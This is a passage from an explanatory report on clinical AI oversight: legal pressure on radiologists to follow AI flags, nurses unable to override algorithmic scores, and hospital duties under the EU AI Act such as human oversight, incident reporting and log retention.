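Staff may know that the tool is wrong and still follow it, because disagreeing is risky for them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

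Jurors are right to ask why a doctor dismissed a correct warning. But radiologists also rightly ignore many false alarms, and those decisions don't lead to lawsuits, so acting on every flag can look safer to doctors. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital that monitors its tool will have that figure for its own patients, which gives doctors a good reason to support monitoring. Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk. These trials were simulated, and there are few real precedents. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry insurance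 and disclose how well their products perform.

Hospitals create similar incentives themselves. If a nurse has to write a paragraph each time she overrides the score but can accept it with one click, she will accept it more often when she is tired. It would be better to ask for a brief reason for a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

Some nurses may have no authority to override the software. Nogueira and Gleason cite a union survey of 2,300 US nurses in which 69% of those working where AI heavily directs care said that the algorithm routinely contradicts what they know is right. Nogueira and Gleason add that most can't override it. Their opinion article reports a union's figures, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but a hospital can easily check whether its own software has an override button and whether nurses dare to use it. If there is no button, the nurse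 is not making the decision, and the hospital shouldn't hold her responsible for it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for emergency triage and most AI that regulators treat as a medical device, so a deterioration score would usually qualify.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A system whose score a nurse can't override would probably not meet these requirements.

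Article 26 covers organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and tell staff before introducing a high-risk system at work.

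Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and vaguer. It requires organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who use AI know enough about it for their role. It does not require a course or examination, so a hospital could comply without testing whether nurses catch a wrong score.

Under the Act, Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed replacing Article 4's literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. A hospital should therefore take its deadlines from the current amended text, because guidance written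 for the original may be out of date.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for some kinds of monitoring. A cancer that a radiologist and her software both missed may not be found for two years, and a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would then have no record of what the software showed her. Where data protection law allows it, a screening unit should keep its logs at least until it has the results of the next screening round.
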